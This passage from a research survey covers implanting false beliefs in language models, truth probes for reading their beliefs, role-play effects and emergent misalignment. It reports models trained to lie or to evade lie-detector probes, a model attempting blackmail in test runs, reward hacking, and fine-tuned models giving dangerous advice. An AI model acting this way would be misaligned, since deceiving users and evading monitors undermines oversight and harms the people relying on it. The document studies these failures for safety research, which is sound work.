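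The cheese experiment fits the distinction between adding and overriding, since models presumably have no strong prior association between cream cheese and patriotism. The experiment with agents fits less well, because those models already had a strong tendency to misbehave and the combined training mostly removed it. But the fine-tuning in that experiment included direct examples of good behaviour. Jose and Stastny's models got no such examples, so they had only the documents to counteract the old association.

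Timing may also matter. Li and colleagues trained on their documents before post-training, when SDF does the least damage according to Nutter and colleagues. Jose and Stastny started from an already post-trained assistant. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the documents about consequentialism worked on the same assistant, but it could still account for some of the extra misalignment. Measuring how misaligned the consequentialist reward hackers became would help test this.

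### Later training as a test of belief

Jose and Stastny's model passed the belief tests, and those tests gave no warning of what the belief would do in later training. A researcher who wants to know that has to run some later training and measure the result. For the misalignment scores in the table, the effect of the documents on learning is

(0.432 − 0.298) − (0.298 − 0.265) = 0.101.

A belief that worked as an inoculation would have made this number negative. The comparison requires models with and without the belief, several runs of each, and training whose side effects should depend on whether the model holds the belief. This takes much more work than asking questions, but a small version could show whether a belief has any effect when no one is asking about it.

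Such a test wouldn't reveal why a belief had no effect. The model may never have linked it to the coding problems. An inoculation prompt includes the favourable view of reward hacking every time the model attempts a problem, whereas a belief in the weights has to affect the model's behaviour without being mentioned. Jang and colleagues' work on invented capitals showed that a model can have learned a fact and still fail to use it when the cues are wrong.

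One of Tan and colleagues' experiments suggests how to check whether the models held the belief but the coding problems failed to activate it. They first trained a small model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation after that training, but not before it. The name "Cooperative Debugging Paradigm" could serve as a similar cue, because it is meaningful only to a model trained on Jose and Stastny's documents. A researcher could add the name to the coding prompts without explaining it. If misalignment then stopped rising in the models trained on the documents, but not in the others, the trained models already held the belief and the coding problems had failed to activate it.

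## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Researchers often can't tell from a model's output whether the model lacks a belief or has one that isn't affecting its behavior. They can also look for the belief in the model's activations, using truth probes like the ones Slocum and colleagues tried on implanted claims.

### How a truth probe works

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list contains 4,096 numbers. We can treat a list as the coordinates of a point in *activation space*, which has 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* in this space is a fixed combination of changes to the coordinates, like "north-east" on a map. If the points for true statements usually lie further along some direction than the points for false ones, researchers call that direction a *truth direction*.

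Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes in the usual way:

1. Collect statements whose truth is known. One of their sets has 1,594 statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations of one layer at the last token. Information in these models only flows forward, so the last token is the only one whose activations can reflect the whole statement.
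3. Fit a logistic classifier to most of the statements (here 1,116 of them).
4. Use the classifier to score the remaining 478.

The classifier's formula is

Pr(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

Here *h* is the statement's activations, *μ* is the average activations over the training statements, and *w* is a list of weights that defines the direction. The dot product multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives the statement's position along the direction. The function σ turns this position into a number between 0 and 1. For example, in two dimensions with *w* = (2, −1), a statement at (1.5, 1) from the average has position 2 and a score of 0.88, and one at (−1, 0.5) has position −2.5 and a score of 0.08.

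Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one has an AUROC of 0.

### What has held up from the early work

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an even simpler method to find a truth direction: they took the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained on number comparisons (such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") correctly classified translations of Spanish words as right or wrong more than 95% of the time.

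This result has held up. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated that a classifier using only the wording would be 49% accurate, compared with 97% for the probes. But a probe fitted only to "larger than" statements was right about "smaller than" statements 7% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the larger one. The probe in the smaller model had apparently learned something like "the first number is bigger", which gives the wrong answer when the comparison is reversed.

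Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models used these directions. They asked a model to label statements as true or false while they shifted its activations along a direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, shifting along their best direction moved its answers about false statements 85% of the way to its usual answers about true ones, and its answers about true statements 97% of the way to its usual answers about false ones. A direction found by logistic regression in the same data classified statements about as well, but moved the answers only 33% and 52% of the way. So an accurate probe may not identify what the model relies on.

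### Finding a direction without labels

People can only label statements whose truth they know, which is a problem if they want to learn what a model knows that they don't. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS starts with yes-or-no questions, each written twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions, to remove the effect of the answer word itself.

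The probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> of being true. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of

*L* = [*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

The first term is the consistency loss. Exactly one of the two answers is right, so their probabilities should add up to 1, and this term penalizes the probe when they don't. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything would have no consistency loss, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. The total loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01.

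The loss stays the same if *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> swap places. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups, but researchers need other information to tell which group is true.

Across five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS was still 83.8% accurate on that model. This was an early sign that it might be possible to read the correct answer from a model's activations even when its output is wrong.

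CCS itself has held up less well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested it in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, using a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion weights and a set of simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. One probe gave sentences without "not" an average score of 0.97 and sentences with "not" an average of 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies both terms of the loss perfectly.

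Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a better way of removing the effect of "not" wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because many properties other than truth satisfy the same rules. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it isn't, also add up to 1.

### Alice and Bob

The most encouraging evidence that compartmentalized beliefs can be read from a model's activations comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition problems, for instance, the first digit of Bob's sums is one too high, so he would accept 222 + 222 = 544. They fine-tuned eight original models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96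 "quirky" models.

They fitted probes only to prompts with Alice's name, where the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either one. On Bob's prompts, a probe that tracked the model's next answer would repeat Bob's mistakes, while one that tracked the truth would still give the right answers.

Mallen and colleagues measured success by

recovered share = (*A* − *A*<sub>floor</sub>) / (*A*<sub>ceiling</sub> − *A*<sub>floor</sub>),

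where *A* is the probe's AUROC on Bob's prompts. The ceiling comes from a probe fitted to Alice's correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one fitted to Bob's mistaken answers in Bob's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, they fitted the probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tried them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type then had an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is about three quarters of the gap.

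Probes worked best in the middle layers. Probes in later layers sometimes repeated Bob's mistakes, presumably because those layers are closer to producing the answer. In the harder test, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the questions, as its inventors intended.

So a model's activations can contain usable information about the truth even in a context where its answers are reliably false. But this case was very favourable, because the researchers knew which name went with honest answers and the two kinds of prompt were otherwise the same. They also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the recovered share in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%.

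These models also may not have believed anything false. Some prompts asked "Does Bob think that..." followed by a claim about a city or a book. A model can answer correctly from what it has learned about Bob without sharing his opinion.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used models that more clearly believed one thing and said another. Cooney trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for signs that they believed the opposite of what they said. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, probes caught them fairly well, and did better with more capable models. Every detector based on activations did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie. A language model that judged the written reasoning still did well, though partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

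Mallen and colleagues' models had also learned their false answers in training, so learning them that way can't by itself explain why probes did so well on these models. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted each probe to the same kind of question they tested it on, which an overseer looking for an unknown lie can't do.

### Accuracy is not enough

Levinstein and Herrmann found problems with labelled probes too. Their probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of scientific statements, but only 37 to 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". New probes fitted to both the original statements and negated sentences about companies still classified only 53 to 60% of the negated scientific statements correctly.

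Poulis and colleagues found that the choice of layer can make a big difference. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to plain statements about cities mislabeled almost all negated statements, but in the middle layers it classified them well. This doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers of a different model.

A probe can also classify statements correctly by detecting a property other than truth. Researchers have to fit probes to statements that everyone agrees on, and the true ones are also commonly believed and accepted by scientists. On the questions where a probe would be most useful, a statement can have one of these properties without the others.

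A probe that tracks the truth might still not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes. A probe could likewise extract the truth from activations that the model uses in some way other than as beliefs.

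In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it follows the rules of logic and probability, so that a statement and its negation get opposite values and a rewording makes no difference.
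- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works for every subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

The negation detector that CCS found is a probe that passes a simple test of coherence but fails on accuracy. The forecasts based on the uncle's advice are accurate but fail the test of use, because the uncle doesn't act on them.

Compartmentalization mostly threatens uniformity, and its effect on probe scores could be easy to misread. Suppose a model treats the inverse cube law as true when it solves physics problems and as false when it criticizes essays. If the truth direction is the same in both contexts, only the statement's position along it changes, and one probe can detect the split. But if the direction changes between contexts, a probe fitted to one context would give unreliable scores in the other, and we could not infer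 from a low score there whether the model believes the cube law.

A researcher could check for this by including statements about which nobody expects the model's beliefs to change. If the probe still separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" in both contexts, a large change in its score for the cube law is much better evidence of a split.

Such a check seems necessary because small changes to a prompt can alter the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction in many layers was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reported that adding irrelevant text also had a sizeable effect on a statement's score, which is its position along the direction. As with the gap *G* between a model's answers in two contexts, a change in a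 probe's score means little unless it is clearly larger than the change that irrelevant text causes.

### Unfamiliar wording and topics

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how much truth directions depend on familiar wording. They added typos to true and false statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC started at 0.96 or higher on simple statements and fell steadily as the text became less like the model's training data.

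Even when they fitted new probes to the altered text each time, the activations separated true from false less clearly, so the problem wasn't just that old probes didn't carry over. This happened in all four model families they tested, even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Larger models were no more robust. However, some of the decline may have occurred because typos and machine translation can make a statement harder to understand or change its meaning.

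A probe can do poorly on harder questions even when the subject stays the same. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". It scored only 0.57 on similar statements with five cities. A probe fitted to the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but in a different direction. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may do better.

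*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with Llama 3.3 70B. It tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics, and facts within fiction. A probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55, little better than guessing, on lies the model told to please a user.

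To collect those lies, they asked the model science questions, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. This may understate the probes' accuracy, because the model may sometimes have believed the user, in which case there was no lie to detect.

A probe fitted to all the kinds of data together worked well on each of them, including these lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has both general truth directions and narrower ones, and that a probe fitted to one kind of data finds a mixture of the two. This would explain why some studies find a universal truth direction and others don't.

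The general direction is not necessarily what the model believes. Shifting the model's activations along narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, but shifting them along the general direction made it slightly worse. The most uniform representation found may therefore fail the standard of use.

### What a model says and what it represents

The result on fiction supports uniformity but makes beliefs harder to read. A probe fitted to facts about the world also tends to rate "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, though the model presumably doesn't believe that Frodo existed. The probe seems to track something closer to "true in the setting this text is about", and that setting can change with the context.

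This limits what a probe can reveal about a false claim. The table shows the four possibilities.

| | The model represents the claim as false | The model represents the claim as true |
|---|---|---|
| The model asserts the claim | Conflict (a quirky model giving Bob's answer) | No conflict (a model with a plausible implanted belief) |
| The model denies the claim | No conflict (an honest and well-informed model) | Conflict (a model that hides a mistaken belief to please a user) |

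A probe can expose a lie only when the model's output conflicts with what the model represents as true. If a model asserts a falsehood and also represents it as true in that context, the probe's reading matches the output, as it did with standard probes for most of the claims Slocum and colleagues implanted.

Evidence from role-play is mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to speak as historical figures barely changed how its activations represented the false beliefs of those figures' time. However, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many existing probes failed to flag falsehoods that models told while playing characters who deny established facts.

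Some cases don't fit the table. A model may have no view on a claim, but a probe with only the categories "true" and "false" will still give it a score. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third category for statements that are neither. A model can also mislead people without asserting anything false, which Berger (2026) got models to do in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. And in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to evade their probe, so even a real conflict may go undetected.

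The most important limit of lie detection for compartmentalized beliefs is that a model's words may match its activations in every context. The gravity model might represent its false law as true when it uses the law and as false when it rejects it, so a lie detector would correctly find no lie in either case. Comparing the probe's scores between the two contexts could reveal the split. But as with comparing answers, the researcher would have to pick the right contexts, because a model's activations in one context may contain no sign of what it would represent as true in another.

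## How role-play and conversation change what a model represents as true

A model that says chakras are real may still represent that claim as false, in which case a truth probe could detect the mismatch. But the conversation that led to the statement might also have changed the model's representation, so that the probe classifies the false claim as true. Researchers have found examples of both cases.

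### Conversations that reverse a truth direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions, added each possible answer in turn, and recorded the model's activations at the word "Yes" or "No". This showed how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then fitted a probe to separate factual answers from false ones.

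Their first probe rated false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones when the questions followed a short exchange in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer that fits the conversation, which in an ordinary chat is also the true one. So they fitted a second probe to questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, and labelled the answers by whether they were actually true in both cases.

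They summarized the second probe's readings with a margin,

margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>) − *φ*(*q*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>)],

where *φ* is the probe's raw score, *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> is the factual answer to question *q*<sub>i</sub>, and *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> is the false one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation swaps the two scores, the question adds −5.

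The main tests used two conversations. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both as though Gemma had produced them. Afterwards, the margin for general questions was roughly the same as before, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic was negative. Gemma's own answers also changed, as the accuracy table shows.

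| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system it is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Its own consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

(The questions about consciousness treat a denial as the factual answer. Some philosophers would dispute that, but the chakra questions show the same reversal.)

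Lampinen and colleagues think Gemma was playing a role the conversation had set up, and that its underlying knowledge hadn't changed. When they replayed an argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. They also added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the chatbot criticizes its earlier answers. This moved the margin a good part of the way back, but not above zero.

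When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the chatbot wrote one, the margin changed far less than it did after the conversations. It barely changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. The smaller effect may be because the text is openly fiction or because the model hasn't made the claims itself, but two stories aren't enough to tell.

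These results are a problem for monitoring a model with a fixed probe. After the chakra conversation, such a probe would rate Gemma's false answers as factual, and testing it on general facts wouldn't reveal the problem because it still works on those. We would expect this pattern from a real split in what the model represents as true. But the probe's direction might instead track something like "what the assistant in this conversation would stand by", which differs from the truth only on topics the conversation has covered. Fitting the probe to opposite-day examples rules out one version of this explanation, but others remain possible.

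Steering a model through its activations can go wrong in a similar way. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" in an empty conversation. After the chakra conversation, pushing along the same direction made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. For questions about consciousness, the push worked as intended both before and after. (This was a different direction, taken from just before the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemma uses the one that flipped.)

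The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Larger models generally adapt more to their context, so they may be more prone to the reversal.

### Characters from history

Sturgeon and colleagues got a different answer when they had models play characters from the past. Their 15 main characters included Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared two sets of 120 false statements on similar topics. The character would have believed the first set, which for Darwin included "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and rejected the second. If the model took on Darwin's beliefs, it should represent the first set as more true relative to the second. If playing Darwin merely disturbed how the model represents truth, both sets should shift together.

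A prompt describing the character was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as that person every time. The probe's scores fell for all kinds of statements, but they fell least for the character's own false beliefs. So the prompt had a small selective effect, but these beliefs still scored close to the falsehoods that the character would have rejected.

Sturgeon and colleagues then compared three kinds of training. *Persona fine-tuning* used 300 answers written in the character's voice. *Character training* started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained the model on descriptions of itself written in character. The third kind used bad medical advice, with no historical figure, to produce emergent misalignment, in which the bad behaviour spreads well beyond medicine. The researchers tested that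 model on a separate set of false claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also ran two behavioural tests. In the first, the model had apparently just asserted a false claim, and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama.

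| Training | Rise on the false-to-true scale | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model sounded like Darwin but usually gave up his false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. It still defended 64.9% of the statements that were true both in Darwin's time and now. Character training had a deeper effect, and afterwards the model defended the character's false beliefs 62.3% of the time, compared with 13.5% for falsehoods the character would have rejected. The model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

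The ranking in the first column is uncertain because the figure for character training depends on the layer and the probe's calibration. The reported 0.124 is the rise in the character's false beliefs minus the rise in other falsehoods, measured at layer 30. At that layer, the original model's probe could no longer separate true from false statements in a chat. At layer 56, where that probe did work in a chat and which was the layer used for emergent misalignment, the figure was 0.201. At the same layer, it was 0.04 with the original model's probe and 0.39 with that probe's direction but a new scale.

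The 0.28 for emergent misalignment is an average over only the two of 13 categories of claims that rose the most, denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average over all 13 is about 0.11. The rates of defending and reasoning cover all 13, and they were high even for simple factual errors unrelated to misalignment. So part of what the behavioural tests measured was probably a general reluctance to back down. That can't fully explain the results, because the misaligned model defended its falsehoods more often than it defended ordinary truths (56% against 35%).

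The evidence that emergent misalignment differs from ordinary persona fine-tuning is more convincing. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method, with about 7,000 examples each, to train one model to speak as Ada Lovelace and another to be misaligned. The rise was 0.17 for the Lovelace model, which defended its claims 3.3% of the time, and 0.44 for the misaligned model, which defended its claims 45.8% of the time. They suggest that persona fine-tuning directs the model to a character it can already play, while emergent misalignment partly changes its view of the world.

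### Why the two studies may differ

Both groups describe what they saw as role-play, but the chakra conversation reversed the probe's readings, while the Darwin prompt hardly changed them. One likely reason is that the model had apparently been making claims about chakras for several turns, whereas the Darwin prompt describes his manner and the limits of his knowledge without mentioning the aether. A model may adapt much more to specific claims it seems to have made than to a general description of who it is.

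The probes also differed. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probe to answers in a chat and read it at the answer word. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted theirs to plain statements outside any chat and read it at the end of a statement in the user's message. The statement's position probably matters little, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved it into the model's message. But a probe fitted to answers may pick up more of what the assistant is committed to saying, while one fitted to plain statements may pick up more of what the model learned in pretraining.

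The studies also had different aims. Lampinen and colleagues chose a few dramatic conversations to find out whether a reversal can happen at all, while Sturgeon and colleagues averaged over 15 characters with 120 beliefs each. To compare the explanations, someone could write a long conversation in which Llama, playing Darwin, argues for the aether, and read both kinds of probe before and after it. If both probes reversed, the content of the conversation would be the likely cause. If only the probe fitted to answers reversed, the two studies probably measured different things.

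### Separating belief from reality within a sentence

A model playing Darwin could in principle keep Darwin's beliefs apart from its own, because models already do this for people they read about. If a text says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, a capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what color the cup is. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) investigates where this separation happens inside models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

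They copied small parts of the model's activations from one text into another and watched how its answer changed. They found a component at the word for the colour, which they call a *slot*, that carries the colour's value. A slot found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, at 87 to 95% of full strength. So the slot stores "blue" or "red" in much the same way for Anna's belief and for reality.

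The model chooses between the two later, at the end of the question, in what the researchers call a *router*. To test this, they took the router component from a text about someone's belief concerning a different object in a different colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The model then always answered with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour from the other text. The inserted component had therefore changed whose view the model reported without supplying the answer. When the researchers removed the matching router component from one model, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 95.6% to 0%.

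A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), reports that models use the same arrangement for other departures from reality, such as fiction and hypothetical situations. If role-play works this way too, a model could represent the aether as false, mark it as something Darwin believed, and select Darwin's view when answering. This is a guess, though it would fit the small changes Sturgeon and colleagues found. The experiments used short sentences about a named character's beliefs, and a model's own beliefs may work differently.

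Information that a probe can read from one place in a model may have its effect somewhere else. A simple probe at the colour word could perfectly distinguish words from the sentence about belief from words from the sentence about reality, even though the slot there doesn't select between the two.

### Making a model treat its prompt as knowledge

If a context usually leaves some trace of disbelief, one might try to remove it through training. Sutradhar and Roger did something close to this. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any claim inside a marked tag in its prompt as true, a method they call *prompt-conditioned SDF*. The belief rate, which is the share of answers that act on a new claim without naming the prompt as its source, rose from 9% to 86%.

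That measure combines two changes. In a separate test with 80 claims, the original model already acted on the claim in 30% of its answers, but it did so without mentioning the source in only 8%. So the training made the model go along with the claims more often, which is clearly about belief, and also stopped it from saying where they came from, which is less clearly so.

This is why they also used the Jacobian lens to see which words the model's activations were pushing it towards. For the activations *h*<sub>l</sub> in layer *l*, the lens computes

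word scores = *U* · norm(*J*<sub>l</sub>*h*<sub>l</sub>).

The matrix *J*<sub>l</sub> estimates how a change in these activations would carry through the remaining layers. The function "norm" rescales the result, and *U* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. Sutradhar and Roger took the ten highest-scoring tokens at each point and counted how many matched a list of 50 English and Chinese terms meaning something like "false" or "mistaken".

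They took one set of readings just after the model had finished reading the claim and before it saw a question.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Average count of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false claim it learned | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A false claim that another model learned | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
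| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

In the new model, the counts for false and true claims were almost the same. Fitting a new lens to each trained model didn't change this, so an outdated lens doesn't explain it. But the count also fell for simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The training may have made the model less likely to register falsehoods in any system prompt.

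A low count also doesn't guarantee a firm belief. After a user objected twice, the new model still held to the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original. The lens reading did not help predict which of its claims the new model would keep.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. They acknowledge that it may have learned only to leave the tag out, without believing the claims any more firmly. The lens provides some independent evidence because it was not used in the reward. After this training, the model tended to abandon claims with higher falsity readings more often under pressure.

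The method may not transfer well to larger models. A newer Qwen model with 27 billion weights acted on the claims about 90% of the time after training on at least 1,000 of them. But it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the tag openly. The researchers also used the tag to tell a version of this model that a test scenario was a real deployment. It attempted blackmail in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the claim, a difference too small to show that the claim had any effect.

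### The author and the character

All these experiments assume some distinction between a model and the role it plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a theory of that distinction. In pretraining, a model has to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it learns to simulate them. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly talk to. The Assistant is like a character in a story that the model writes.

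When a language model writes a character who says that water boils at 50°C, there are two possible explanations. The model may represent the correct temperature but be writing a character who gets it wrong, as a human author might. A probe might then find the right answer, and changing the character should bring it out. Alternatively, the model itself may lack the fact in that context, in which case changing the character won't help.

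The theory also suggests that a context that brings in a different character should bring in that character's other opinions too, including ones nobody mentioned. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned in training to use old-fashioned names for birds and then also said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. A knowledge edit, by contrast, changes one claim and often leaves its consequences unchanged. A change of character is therefore a plausible explanation when several related beliefs change together between two contexts, but a poor one when a single belief changes alone.

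However, one character's preferences can affect what a model writes as another. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is flipping a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and a harmful one. The model had to continue the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences shouldn't have mattered. It still gave the coin an 88% chance of landing on the side that led to the task Claude prefers, and a 1% chance of landing on the other. Across many versions of this test, the model showed no such preference before post-training. Marks and colleagues don't think this kind of evidence settles whether the Assistant character explains everything a model does, or whether the underlying model has aims of its own.

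The post *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a more direct test. A model that works like an author predicting a character called Qwen should reproduce the mistakes it expects Qwen to make, whereas a model that simply is Qwen should use everything it knows. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents saying that a certain claim is false but that Qwen believes it. They then questioned the model under system prompts that told it that it was Qwen, that it was Claude, or that it should role-play as Qwen. They compared the Qwen and Claude answers to check whether the documents had simply taught the model the false claim, as documents full of warnings did in other experiments.

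For most of the harmless false claims, such as one about which substances an enzyme needs, the model stated the claim more often when told it was Qwen than when told it was Claude. The difference was largest when the model was asked to role-play. The same weights therefore produced a belief that depended on the name in the prompt, which is the kind of compartment the theory predicts. One exception was the well-known myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which the model stated equally often under either name.

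The effect was much weaker for claims that could hurt someone, such as the claim that a toxic compound forms only at high temperatures. Perhaps the model's values affected which false claims it would repeat, though the harmful claims may also have been less plausible. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen held the false belief but didn't adopt the belief itself. The researchers had expected a much stronger effect, and concluded that Qwen3-32B is mostly well described as just being Qwen.

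Even the positive result has another possible explanation. The prompt "You are Qwen3" might work as an instruction to answer the way Qwen would. The researchers suggest training the model to take on the identity without any prompt and then repeating the test.

The gravity model is a harder case for the theory, because the same assistant seems to solve the physics problems and criticize the essay. A request for criticism might bring in a more sceptical character, but the theory predicts very little if every split counts as a change of character. Marks and colleagues describe a direction in activation space that reflects how much a model is behaving like its usual Assistant. A researcher could measure the gravity model's position along this direction in both tasks. If the position stayed the same while a truth probe's reading for the inverse cube law reversed, the split would probably come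 from how the model learned the two laws, not from a change of character.

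## Misaligned behaviour confined to certain contexts

A model can behave well in some contexts and badly in others without believing anything false. For example, a model that gives safe recipes for chicken but puts something poisonous in its recipes for fish may know that the ingredient is poisonous, and may even choose it for that reason.

A tendency to misbehave only in certain contexts can arise in much the same way as a compartmentalized belief, because training scores each prediction separately, whether the text is about gravity or cooking. But evidence is less likely to correct the tendency than a false belief, as Yudkowsky argued about wrong goals, because a model that poisons only fish makes no factual mistake it could later discover. Better reasoning therefore protects even less against this tendency than against an isolated false belief. A truth probe may not help either, since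 the model need not represent any falsehood as true.

### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a set of open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned. The share rose to 65% when the researchers made the prompts look more like coding tasks.

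In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of preventing or removing emergent misalignment: mixing benign data into the training set, training on benign data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Each could nearly eliminate the misalignment in ordinary tests but leave some that appeared only when the prompt resembled the training data. They call this *conditional misalignment*.

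### Mixing bad data with good

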